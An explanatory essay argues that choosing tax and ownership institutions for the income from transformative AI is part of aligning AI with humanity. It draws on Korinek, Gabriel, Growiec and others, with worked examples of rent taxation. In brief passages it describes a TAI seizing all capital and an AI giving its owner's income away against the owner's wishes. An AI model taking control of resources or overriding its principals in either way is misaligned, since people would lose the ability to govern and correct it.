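# Human-aligned transformative AI and the distribution of its gains

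## The claim and the terms it uses

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that, together with robots, can do essentially all economically valuable work. Nobody has built it yet. If somebody does, employers will have much less reason to pay people, and most income will go to whoever owns the machines. Governments could leave that income with the owners or spread it through taxes, cash payments or wider ownership of the machines. This choice could be seen as ordinary politics, which societies can settle once engineers have made AI safe, or as part of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people want them to pursue. The argument for the second view has five premises and uses several terms from economics.

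### The terms

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, define transformative AI (TAI) as machines that can perform essentially all economically valuable work, including robots that can do physical jobs. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, use a slightly stricter definition, under which the machines must do every such task better than people and without help. Earlier, in 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy defined TAI by its consequences, as any AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

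Both economic definitions concern what machines can do, which may be much more than what firms use them for. Growiec and colleagues call the economic effects of AI so far disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They attribute this to slow adoption and to the investment and reorganisation a firm needs before it benefits from a new technology. Robots could also lag behind software, in which case manual workers might do better than office workers for a time because their work may take longer to automate.

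In economics, capital usually means the buildings, machines and other assets that people own and use to produce things. Growiec and colleagues count compute (the chips and data centres that run AI) and robots as physical capital, alongside traditional equipment and structures, but treat AI software as a separate category. Software can spread almost instantly to any existing hardware, but somebody has to build the hardware, and their results depend on this difference. Labour is the physical or mental work people do.

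Total income divides into what capital earns and what labour earns. If an economy has an amount of capital $K$, each unit of which earns $r$, and people work $L$ hours at an average wage $w$, then out of a total income $Y$:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{rK}{Y}, \qquad \text{labour share} = \frac{wL}{Y}$$

With only these two categories, the shares add up to one. Where economists count AI software separately, it has a third share, which also goes to owners. Wages can rise while the labour share falls. For example, if an economy's income grows from 100 to 1,000 and the part workers receive grows from 60 to 100, workers earn two-thirds more, but their share drops from 60% to 10%.

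Capital income is everything owners receive from capital. Growiec and colleagues often call it "rents", which can mislead because Korinek and Lockwood use that word only for returns above what was needed to induce an investment.

Distributive institutions are the rules of tax, transfer and ownership that determine who ends up with income. At present the labour market distributes much of that income, since most people live largely on their own wages or those of someone in their household. Korinek and Lockwood point out that governments in advanced economies also get most of their tax revenue from labour income, so that revenue could shrink just when more people need support.

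Some researchers say an AI system has direct alignment if it reliably does what its operator wants, and social alignment if its goals also fit those of society, including everyone the system affects. Human-aligned TAI, in the broad sense, is TAI that serves human interests. Growiec and colleagues don't define "human-aligned", but the scenario they set aside gives a good idea of what they mean. In it, TAI ignores human property rights, takes over all physical capital and sets human incomes at any level it likes, possibly zero. Their policy analysis assumes that people avoid such a takeover, so human-aligned TAI in their paper is roughly TAI that has not taken the economy away from humans. Their paper is about which humans own the economy in that case.

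### How near transformative AI is

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. For example, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent may take only minutes.

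METR plots these horizons over time, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates the plot. The earlier version showed the length of task that leading models can complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The new version adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Growiec and colleagues, writing in September, cite a longer doubling time of seven months, from METR's 2025 work.

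The speed of improvement is better established than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

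Checkable tasks are also the ones that best suit current training methods. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that runs or a correct sum, but they have no such signal for a good choice of research project. METR's November update included some work that is harder to check, and Newsroom America reports two results. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. For a test closer to ordinary employment, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, which included the newest flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

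Forecasts of when AI will close that gap differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The question concerned a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The question left out physical work, so TAI in the full sense could come later.

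The panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. It answered six months before METR's latest figures. Its median guesses for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, but METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

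Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, are at the far end of the range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They moved their dates earlier mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

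The argument about distribution concerns what happens if TAI arrives, so a reader can follow it without deciding whether that will be next year or mid-century. The date affects how long societies have to prepare.

### The argument

In their September 2026 paper, Growiec and two colleagues, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, survey what governments could do about the resulting inequality. The options include universal basic income (a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone), universal basic capital (an ownership stake in productive capital for everyone), state-issued permits to build compute and robots, and taxes on capital, compute, robots, AI use, land, energy, consumption and wealth. For the main proposals, they examine what would happen to inequality while AI remains a tool, once it can do some essential tasks alone, and once it can do all of them. They conclude that "in a world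 with human-aligned transformative AI", policies that spread capital income widely are the most likely to reduce inequality lastingly.

In that sentence alignment is the background condition, and redistribution is what a society does once the condition holds. The argument at issue here connects the two more tightly:

1. Aligning AI with humans concerns what AI does for people broadly, and not only whether it obeys its operator.
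2. Under TAI, nearly all income goes to capital.
3. Few people own most of the capital.
4. An outcome that leaves most people with little conflicts with human interests or values.
5. Only institutions that reach capital income can change that outcome.

**Conclusion:** choosing those institutions is part of aligning TAI with humans.

In a hypothetical economy, every company's AI systems design its products, run its factories and carry out every instruction exactly as its owners intend. By premises 2 and 3, the income goes to a small group of owners, and the rest of the population has little to sell that anyone needs to buy. This is a bad outcome for humans by premise 4 and therefore a failure of alignment by premise 1, although the systems would count as aligned if alignment meant obedience. By premise 5, the remedy is to change tax and ownership rules, since making the systems more obedient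 would not change who receives the income.

Growiec and colleagues argue for premises 2, 3 and 5. They support premise 2, on where income goes, with a growth model in which the capital share approaches one after machines can replace people in all essential tasks. For premise 3, on ownership, they cite American figures from Trammell and Patel (2025). The Gini coefficient, which is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They attribute the contrast between labour and capital to the fact that each person has only one brain but can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children. They expect the ownership of AI services to be even more uneven, because training a leading model costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the market.

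On premise 5, they write that only policies aimed at the ownership of physical capital, or at the income from it, will be effective against income inequality under TAI. The word "only" is a little stronger than their detailed results. They find that a tax on the use of AI software does almost nothing to reduce inequality in the long run, but that taxes on consumption, energy or land do reduce it, though less strongly or less surely than taxes on capital.

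They give no argument for premise 1. They assume alignment, and when they discuss AI systems that come to own capital themselves, they say that aligning such systems is outside the paper's scope.

The paper does not defend premise 4 either: "We also do not impose any social preferences over the extent of inequality." It says that it describes how technology and policy affect inequality instead of providing "normative prescriptions", and it leaves moral conclusions to later research. The introduction does mention "worrying trends", which sounds like a judgement, but nothing in the model depends on it. The policy result shows which tools would work if a government wanted less inequality. Someone who did not mind inequality could accept every equation in the paper and recommend no policy.

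Their measure of inequality also doesn't show whether people are left with little, as premise 4 claims. It tracks the spread of incomes relative to the average, so doubling everyone's income would not change it. A society could be very unequal by this measure while its poorest members lived better than they do now. A defender of premise 4 therefore has to say whether "little" means too little to live well or only far less than the owners of the machines have. The phrase "interests or values" requires a similar choice, since what is good for people may differ from what they would endorse. Moral argument bears on both, while evidence about what people choose when asked bears mainly on what they would endorse.

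## What it means for AI to be aligned with humans in general

The argument's first premise is that aligning AI with humans concerns what AI does for people broadly, not only whether it obeys its operator. Whether that is true depends partly on what "alignment" means, and researchers use the word in several ways. *Desired behaviors*, an article on the ethics of machine learning, cites as a notable early use the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute issued in 2017. They call for highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour "align with human values". That phrase doesn't specify whose values count when people want different things.

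### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment with an AI system's operator from social alignment, which takes into account the welfare of everyone the system affects. The operator is the person or organisation that creates, runs and controls the system.

They give an example of each kind of failure. A developer called Ted wants a résumé-screening system free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The system learns to use names, addresses and universities as stand-ins for race, and its hiring decisions are still biased. Ted did not get what he wanted, so this is a failure of direct alignment. Another developer, Mark, builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. It works, but political polarisation rises sharply, and Mark keeps running it after he finds out. He got what he wanted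 but harmed other people, so this is a failure of social alignment.

Korinek and Balwit also tell a version of Mark's story in which the model and its effects are the same, but the polarisation dismays him. In this version the model is a failure of direct alignment, because the goal he gave it was too narrow.

Direct alignment can fail because the operator has not worked out what they want or conveys it badly, or because the system acts on it wrongly. Better engineering can help with all three problems. Social alignment can fail even when the engineering is perfect, so Korinek and Balwit look mainly to social norms, laws and taxes to achieve it.

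### One AI system in two economies

Suppose an AI system can do all the work in an economy of 100 people and always does exactly what its operator intends. In one version of this economy, a single person owns the system and every machine it uses. In the other, all 100 people own them equally through a company that pays everyone the same dividend. Both versions have the same software and machines, and each produces 1,000 units of consumption a year. The single owner consumes 901 units and leaves one for each of the other 99 people, while under shared ownership everyone consumes ten.

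The system has direct alignment in both economies because the owner and the company each get what they asked for. Korinek and Balwit quote a definition from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, under which an AI system is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The system also meets this definition in both economies.

Judging social alignment requires comparing the two outcomes for society as a whole. Korinek and Balwit describe a benchmark for this called ideal social alignment. It assumes that society has clear preferences over every choice the AI system might face, and that society itself builds, runs and controls the system. Because society is then the operator, social alignment reduces to direct alignment.

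Economists often represent society's preferences by a social welfare function, which gives each outcome a score. If person $i$ consumes $c_i$ and gets utility $u(c_i)$ from it, the functions that Korinek and Balwit offer are:

$$W_{\text{utilitarian}} = \sum_i u(c_i), \qquad W_{\text{total}} = \sum_i c_i, \qquad W_{\text{Rawlsian}} = \min_i u(c_i)$$

The utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. If an extra unit of consumption is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one, this reduces to total consumption. The utilitarian scores in the table instead use the natural logarithm of consumption as utility, so each doubling of a person's consumption is worth the same. The Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the utility of the worst-off person.

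| What the function counts | Single owner | Shared ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sum of utilities | 6.8 | 230.3 |
| Consumption of the worst-off person | 1 | 10 |

Two of the functions rank shared ownership far above single ownership, but total consumption is the same under both. A society that cared only about the total would have no reason to object to a single owner. Taking everyone's welfare into account therefore doesn't guarantee concern for how welfare is distributed, and premise 1 alone isn't grounds for rejecting the single-owner economy.

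### What a divided society can agree on

No real society has complete preferences, and Korinek and Balwit do not think that combining individual preferences could produce them. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed the difficulty in 1785. Imagine that three voters choose between paying everyone cash, giving everyone shares in the machines, and doing nothing. Their rankings are:

- Voter 1: cash, shares, nothing
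- Voter 2: shares, nothing, cash
- Voter 3: nothing, cash, shares

Two of the three prefer cash to shares, two prefer shares to nothing, and two prefer nothing to cash. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, every rule for combining people's rankings into one consistent social ranking breaks at least one of a few mild conditions, unless it lets a single person decide everything.

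Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ordering instead. Even if people can't agree on how to rank options B and C, they may agree that option A is better than both. They formally define an AI system as socially aligned if its choices fit the rankings that society generally agrees on, and as misaligned if its choices contradict those rankings. If society has no agreed ranking of two options, choosing one over the other doesn't make the system misaligned. They suggest that near-universal agreement might be enough, such as the agreement that saving lives is good.

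The larger a group is, the less its members agree on. Premise 1 is about humans in general, so the relevant group is all of humanity, and Korinek and Balwit name only a few things on which humanity more or less agrees. Two of these are that AI should not cause human extinction and that humans should have a part in the gravest decisions of autonomous weapons. They also suggest, more tentatively, that nearly everyone would oppose developing an AI system that displaces all human labour unless people have enough material resources to survive. They do not cite a survey for this, but few people seem likely to disagree.

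By this definition, the system in the single-owner economy is fairly clearly socially misaligned if one unit of consumption is too little to live on, because it then contradicts a preference that almost everyone shares. If the owner instead pays enough tax to give the other 99 people a modest, secure living and keeps the rest, there may be no agreed ranking for the system to contradict, because people disagree about how much inequality is acceptable. Social alignment as Korinek and Balwit define it therefore supports a minimum income much more clearly than equal shares. Applied to premise 4, it covers people left with too little to live on, but it covers people who merely have far less than the owners only if societies agree that such a gap is wrong.

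### Whose intentions, interests and values

Another way to sort the definitions is by what the AI system should follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers six possibilities, each after the first meant to fix a fault in an earlier one. An AI system that follows instructions literally may give people what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Gabriel mentions a program trained to score highly in a boat-racing game, which circled to collect points and never finished the race. A system that follows intentions avoids such mistakes, but people sometimes intend foolish or harmful things. It could instead follow the preferences that people reveal in their behaviour, but these include addictions and malice. It could follow only preferences that are rational and well informed, but these can still be malicious.

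Gabriel therefore turns to interests, meaning what is objectively good for someone, such as health, shelter, education and social relationships. Interests are also an incomplete guide, because stealing may be in a person's interest without being right. The last possibility is to align AI with values, so that the system does what it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society.

Gabriel deals mainly with one person and one AI system, and in that setting the single owner's system passes almost every test of alignment. It follows the owner's instructions, intentions and preferences, and 901 units of consumption serve the owner's interests very well. The system fails if the test is everyone's interests, because a different use of the same output would make 99 people much better off. Judging the system by interests instead of intentions therefore changes the result only if the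 interests of non-owners count too. Gabriel accepts that an account based on interests needs further principles to decide whose interests count and how to trade them off.

Following the economist Amartya Sen, Gabriel also points out that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less because they don't expect to get more. If the 99 non-owners grew used to their one unit and stopped complaining, an AI system that learned from their behaviour might treat them as content, so their silence would be poor evidence that the system was aligned with them.

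Gabriel argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, which he considers more pressing than identifying the true moral theory. Later work builds this into the definition of alignment. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense in certain ways, such as letting its user dominate other people, or benefiting its developer while undermining valuable institutions. Favouring the user at the developer's expense is less of a concern, since strong privacy protections, for example, may be bad for business without being morally wrong.

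Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, reports that Gabriel and Geoff Keeling use the same four parties in a 2025 article, which describes alignment as treating claims fairly. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk on that work, explains that obedience is not enough because developers have to be able to justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects. The principles that guide the system should therefore come from a fair process. Lange's own proposal is narrower and concerns the duties of loyalty and care that developers owe to users. It would not help a person who loses a job to a system they have never used, since that person can make a claim only as a member of society.

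In the single-owner economy, the owner is both user and developer, and the system favours the owner at everyone else's expense. Whether it does so disproportionately depends on the principles that a fair process would produce. It is hard to imagine 99 people agreeing under fair conditions to live on one unit each, but if they did, there would be no obvious reason on this account to call the system misaligned. Even equal ownership might be objectionable if a small group had imposed it by force, so an economy's distribution is not enough to judge it by when the standard is fair process.

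Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also rely on agreement, but apply it to each system separately. They propose that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their social roles, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate those standards. But in an economy with many systems, an AI factory manager might meet every standard for factory managers, and an AI accountant every standard for accountants, while 99 people remained poor because of faulty rules of ownership and tax.

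### Whether a lost wage is an externality

Korinek and Balwit describe social alignment as making AI systems take account of externalities, which they define as effects on people who did not agree to them and receive no compensation from the beneficiary. The 99 presumably earned wages before the AI system arrived, and a lost wage fits this definition. They note, however, that it is a pecuniary externality, one that works through prices, and economists usually treat these differently from other externalities.

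Factory smoke is the standard example of an ordinary externality. The factory does not pay for the harm its smoke does to neighbours, so it produces too much smoke, which leaves society as a whole worse off. A ten-dollar fall in a wage, by contrast, only transfers money, because the employer or the customers gain the ten dollars that the worker loses. If markets are competitive and complete, the result is still efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making another worse off. Standard theory therefore does not count such pecuniary externalities as market failures, and treats helping the losers as a matter for redistributive policy.

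Korinek and Balwit give a similar example. When one company improves its AI system, it may take customers from a rival and harm it badly. Society accepts this as competition, provided it is lawful and consumers benefit, so the system is still socially aligned. By the same reasoning, a lost wage is not automatically a failure of alignment, because that depends on whether society has an agreed preference about what should happen to the worker.

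Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that the efficiency case for ignoring lost wages is weaker than it looks because it depends on an insurance market that does not exist. In that market, people would buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators. If we apply this to the economy of 100 people, each person would have a 1% chance of consuming 901 units and a 99% chance of consuming one, for an average of ten. Anyone who dislikes risk would prefer ten units for certain, and so would agree in advance that the eventual owner should compensate the rest. This insurance would make the single-owner economy very like the shared one.

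In reality, workers cannot buy this insurance. The contracts would have to date back generations, when it would have been hard to write them because no one had a clear idea of AI. The innovators who would have to sell the insurance also know more about the technology than the workers do. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that without such a market, falling wages do cause inefficiency, and that redistribution brings the economy closer to what complete markets would have produced.

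Korinek and Stiglitz argue that technological progress can make everyone better off if redistribution costs nothing and governments actually do it. If it costs too much, for example because taxes discourage useful work and investment, it may be impossible to compensate the losers, who then have good reason to oppose the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that the cost is always high. They write that there is little reason to think Bill Gates would have innovated much less if he had known in advance that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

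Nobody signed the contract that the insurance argument describes, so a person who thinks that only actual agreements create obligations can reject the argument. Korinek and Stiglitz also admit that innovators would have little reason to make an effort if they had insured away all their returns. The argument supports substantial compensation, but it does not show that everyone should receive exactly the same amount.

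*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2019) defends a version of the standard view even when taxes are imperfect. In its model, the government can tax labour income and the firms that the new technology affects, but lacks the full range of taxes that theory recommends. Technological progress is still always welcome in this model, and as valuable as it would be in an ideal economy. This suggests that lost wages are a reason to choose good taxes, not a defect in the technology. The result does not justify the single owner keeping everything. Also, one of the model's main taxes falls on labour income, of which there would be very little under TAI.

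Korinek and Stiglitz's *Steering Technological Progress* (2026) finds that designing AI so that workers keep their wages is worth more when social safety nets work badly. As technology lowers the value of labour, the benefit of steering it in workers' favour first grows, then declines past a critical threshold, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. TAI is the extreme case, since it would leave little paid work to protect. If this result holds, designing TAI to protect wages could not replace taxes and transfers.

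### Human control and fair distribution

The TAI in the single-owner economy is human-aligned in the sense that a human controls all of it, but not in the wider sense of serving people in general, at least if the other 99 people have too little to live on.

The model that Growiec and colleagues use helps explain the appeal of the wider sense. They observe that, for inequality within a country, it makes no difference whether an autonomous AI or a foreign owner takes part of the income. Likewise, the 99 have one unit each whether the rest goes to a human or to a machine. It would be strange to call the first case a complete success of alignment and the second a catastrophic failure. But human control still matters because it makes redistribution possible, though not certain. A legislature can tax a human owner, whereas a TAI that had seized the economy could ignore the law.

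A critic can object that the wider sense applies a technical term to ordinary politics. Engineers can test whether a system does what its operator wants, but they have no test for whether an economy is fair, and a company that promised to deliver fairness would be claiming an authority that belongs to voters. The wider sense also seems to imply, oddly, that a new law on ownership could turn a misaligned system into an aligned one without any change to the code, since the two imaginary economies run identical software. The Asilomar Principles name alignment and the sharing of gains separately. They call for "shared benefit" and "shared prosperity", according to *AI4People*, a comparison of several sets of AI principles.

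Direct alignment has the same odd consequence as the wider sense. Mark's recommender is directly aligned if he doesn't mind polarisation but not if he does, even though the code is the same. Alignment is a relation between a system and some people, so it can change when the people do. Keeping both terms is a practical answer to the worry about testing, because engineers can go on testing direct alignment without anyone having to pretend that a company's tests can show an economy to be fair. The narrow definition is not politically neutral either, since under it the goals that count are those of whoever operates the system.

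The critic could still say that distribution can wait until engineers have solved the technical problem. This resembles what Gabriel calls the "simple thesis", that researchers can solve technical alignment first and then load whatever values they like. He doubts it because the methods used to build AI may limit which values it can hold. For instance, training a system to maximise a reward suits moral theories that maximise some good better than it suits theories based on rights. This objection does not carry over easily to taxes, because a government can tax a company regardless of how it trained its models. If delaying distribution is dangerous, the reason is more likely political, since owners who already receive nearly all the income may be able to block a tax.

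Korinek and Balwit include distributive institutions among the means of social alignment. If society wants an equitable distribution of income, they suggest taxing excessive automation and paying the revenue to workers who lose their jobs. If AI made human workers redundant, they write, society would need new norms for providing people with income. Anyone who adopts their definition therefore has good reason to accept premise 1 and is close to accepting the argument's conclusion. This makes the premise easy to defend, but it also means the premise gives the conclusion only limited support. A critic who prefers the narrow definition can restate the argument as a claim about what a good society should do with TAI, without mentioning alignment, and the other premises would need just as much support.

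### An AI system with human ideas of fairness

Even if AI systems had human ideas of fairness, taxes and ownership rules might still be necessary. Suppose the single owner's AI system had learned such ideas and judged the owner's 901 units unfair. If it kept obeying the owner, its judgement would change nothing. If it gave the money away against the owner's wishes, it would no longer be under human control in any ordinary sense, and it would be enforcing its own view of who owns what.

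A fair-minded AI system would also have to choose between competing human ideas of fairness. Korinek and Balwit describe a human version of this problem, in which a perfectly altruistic operator would achieve ideal social alignment by carrying out society's preferences, but would become a dictator if they misread those preferences or the preferences changed. They consider this a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct the operator. An AI system could make the same mistake for much longer and on a much larger scale.

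*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests when people should accept such decisions. Unelected officials already make many morally contested choices, for example in public health. According to the article, these choices are acceptable if the officials are subject to at least indirect democratic oversight and can give reasonable justifications, which allow the people affected to contest a decision and seek redress. An AI system that shared out income under those conditions would work within an institution. It might do the job better than a human official, but it would still need a law assigning it the task and a way for people to appeal.

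Such a system could make distributive institutions work better. Korinek and Balwit favour imposing some norms directly on AI systems, partly because this can make rules easier to enforce. They point out that a lending algorithm is easier to check for bias than individual loan officers were. Similarly, a law might require AI accountants to refuse to hide their clients' income from the tax authority. This would make tax evasion harder, but a legislature would still have to decide how much tax the owner should pay and who should receive the money.

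## Capital income and economic rent

The more of machine owners' income is economic rent, the more of it a government can take without discouraging them from building more machines. Economic rent is income above what was needed to induce the investment. Some economists who write about AI also use "rents" much more broadly, so two papers can both recommend sharing the rents from AI but propose very different policies.

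### Two meanings of "capital rents"

Growiec and colleagues use "capital rents" to mean all payments for the use of capital, which is the $rK$ in the formula for the capital share. These payments normally cover wear and tear, the return that investors need and any excess above that, but the paper does not separate them. It leaves markups and monopoly power unspecified, and assumes only that each input's pay roughly follows what it contributes to output.

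Korinek and Lockwood count as rent only what exceeds the normal return, which is the risk-adjusted return an investor needs to make a particular investment. Devereux, Auerbach and colleagues (2021), in *Key Issues in Taxing Profit*, explain the normal return as an opportunity cost, meaning what the same money could have earned in another investment of similar risk. Under perfect competition, businesses earn only the normal return. Earning more typically requires market power or something scarce that rivals can't easily copy.

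*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) uses "AI rents" to mean capital income from AI that the public could claim through taxes, public ownership or other means. This is close to the broad meaning of rent because it includes the normal return. Nayebi adds the profit from market power separately, and finds that a concentrated AI industry makes a large public transfer easier to fund because there is more profit to capture. The paper does not recommend monopoly, which can also lock in customers and keep out competitors.

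### A data centre that earns 12 a year

Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and earns 12 a year after depreciation, the yearly loss in value of its buildings and equipment. Investors require 5 a year, because they could earn that much elsewhere at similar risk. The income therefore divides as follows:

$$\underbrace{12}_{\text{capital income}} = \underbrace{5}_{\text{normal return}} + \underbrace{7}_{\text{economic rent}}$$

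Suppose a project returns 12 and investors require 5 to build it, so the other 7 is economic rent. If the government takes 80% of the rent, investors keep 6.4 and still build. If it takes 60% of the whole return, they keep 4.8, so they don't build and the government gets nothing.

A tax on the whole 12 would also leave this data centre worth building if the rate were below about 58%. But a second data centre, on a worse site, might earn only 6. A tax on all of its income would make it not worth building at any rate above about 17%, while even a high tax on only its rent would leave it worth building.

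| Tax | Investors keep, if the data centre earns 12 | Investors keep, if it earns 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of income above 5 | 6.4 (built) | 5.2 (built) |
| 40% of all income | 7.2 (built) | 3.6 (not built) |
| 60% of all income | 4.8 (not built) | 2.4 (not built) |

Devereux and colleagues describe two ways to tax only the rent. Under an allowance for the cost of finance, the company deducts the normal return, here 5 a year, and pays tax on the remaining 7. Under a cash-flow tax, the government taxes money coming in and refunds the same percentage of money going out, including the cost of construction. At a rate of 80%, it would refund 80 of the 100 spent on the data centre and then take 9.6 of each year's 12. Investors would put in 20 and keep 2.4 a year, so they would still earn 12%. If the government also needs a 5% return, 4 of its 9.6 would cover the normal return on its 80. The remaining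 5.6 is the same amount that the allowance would raise at a rate of 80%.

Even a tax on pure rent can influence where a company builds. Suppose a company needs only one data centre, which would earn a rent of 7 in one country and 6 in another. If the first country taxes rent at 80% and the second at 20%, investors would keep 1.4 in the first and 4.8 in the second. They would choose the second country even though the data centre would be less productive there. Land and waterfalls can't move, so taxes on their rents don't have this problem.

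### Where rents could arise, and how long they would last

A high return attracts competitors, and it lasts only while something stops them from supplying more of whatever earns it. Korinek and Lockwood expect several things besides land to become more important as AI spreads, including radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can replicate.

| Source | Why its owners could earn rent | When competition would remove the rent |
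|---|---|---|
| Land | Its supply is almost fixed | Never entirely, though rent falls if producers need less land |
| Energy sites | Good sites and grid connections are scarce | When new plants and connections catch up with demand, except at the best natural sites |
| Spectrum | Only a limited range of frequencies is usable | When better equipment fits enough extra traffic into the same range |
| Minerals | Known deposits are limited | When explorers find more, or manufacturers find substitutes |
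| Unique data | Rivals can't collect the same records | When rivals gather or generate data that works as well |
| Market power | Few companies can supply leading AI models | When new companies can enter and offer equally good models |
| Scarce compute | New chips and data centres take time to build | When supply catches up with demand |

Estimates of what these rents could be worth vary greatly. Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues find in *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus* that land makes up more than half the value of all nonfinancial assets in the United States, which would make it a very large tax base. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of total income. The first figure measures asset values and the second measures yearly income, so both can be correct, but they give very different impressions of how much a land tax could raise.

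Today's land values may also be a poor guide to a world with TAI. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that most of a typical house's value comes from the building or, in cities, from being near other people. They expect both to matter less after full automation. Land itself might eventually become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill it, but for now the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

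Cheap automated goods would not necessarily raise land rents. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy in which people divide their resources between an automated good, a fixed-supply asset such as land, and a third good. The rent on the fixed asset rises only if total spending on the automated good falls. For example, if the automated good's price halves and people buy 1.5 times as much, they spend 25% less on it and can bid more for land. If they buy three times as much, they spend 50% more on it, and land rents fall.

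Song also shows that a fixed stock of chips need not earn a lasting rent. If AI software keeps getting more efficient and people want only a limited amount of output, there are eventually more chips than needed. In a simulation of this case, the rent on compute fell from 64 to almost zero. When the chips instead capped the economy's output below what people wanted, the rent rose from 446 to 607. The simulated economy is invented, so only the direction of these changes matters.

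Market power could be a larger source of rent than any natural resource. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) separates the competitive return on robots, which manufacturers can make more of, from the rent on AI companies' intellectual property. The simulation sets this rent at roughly an eighth of output. Wossnig argues that it could double, or approach half of output, as AI companies gain pricing power and their systems take over whole jobs. These shares are the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate the stakes but are not evidence of how large the rent will be.

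Capital can also receive nearly all income without earning any rent. Growiec and colleagues expect compute and robots to be the bottleneck of a TAI economy, but if many companies can build more of them at cost, competition pushes the return on each one down towards the normal return. In Korinek and Lockwood's basic model of an economy without labour, capital earns all the income, and all of it is normal return.

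### High returns that repay earlier risk

Suppose twelve companies each spend 100 on a data centre for an untested kind of chip. Seven fail and earn nothing, while five succeed and earn 12 a year each. Each success looks like the data centre with a rent of 7, but together the twelve companies earn 60 a year on 1,200 invested, or 5%. If investors require an average of 5% for this kind of risk, there is no rent. The extra 7 that each successful company earns is a quasi-rent, a high return that compensates investors for the risk they took earlier.

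If the government took 80% of that 7 from each successful company, the average return would fall to about 2.7%, and investors who expected the tax would not fund any of the twelve. A government could still impose the tax by surprise, because the five working data centres would keep running. But investors would then be less willing to fund the next untested chip, because they would expect another surprise tax.

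Korinek and Lockwood regard this as a central difficulty in taxing rent. Accounts show what an investment earned, but not how likely it was to fail when investors chose it. The companies that failed may have closed long before anyone debates a tax on the survivors. The problem may be harder with AI companies, which Growiec and colleagues suspect are now keeping prices low to grow quickly. If so, part of their later profit will repay earlier losses, and part may come from the market power that the low prices helped them gain.

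A cash-flow tax would solve this in theory, because the government would refund part of the cost of failures as well as taxing successes. At a rate of 80%, the government would pay 960 towards the twelve data centres and receive 48 a year, a return of exactly 5%, so it would gain nothing where there was no rent to tax. Korinek and Lockwood note that governments find it hard to treat gains and losses equally.

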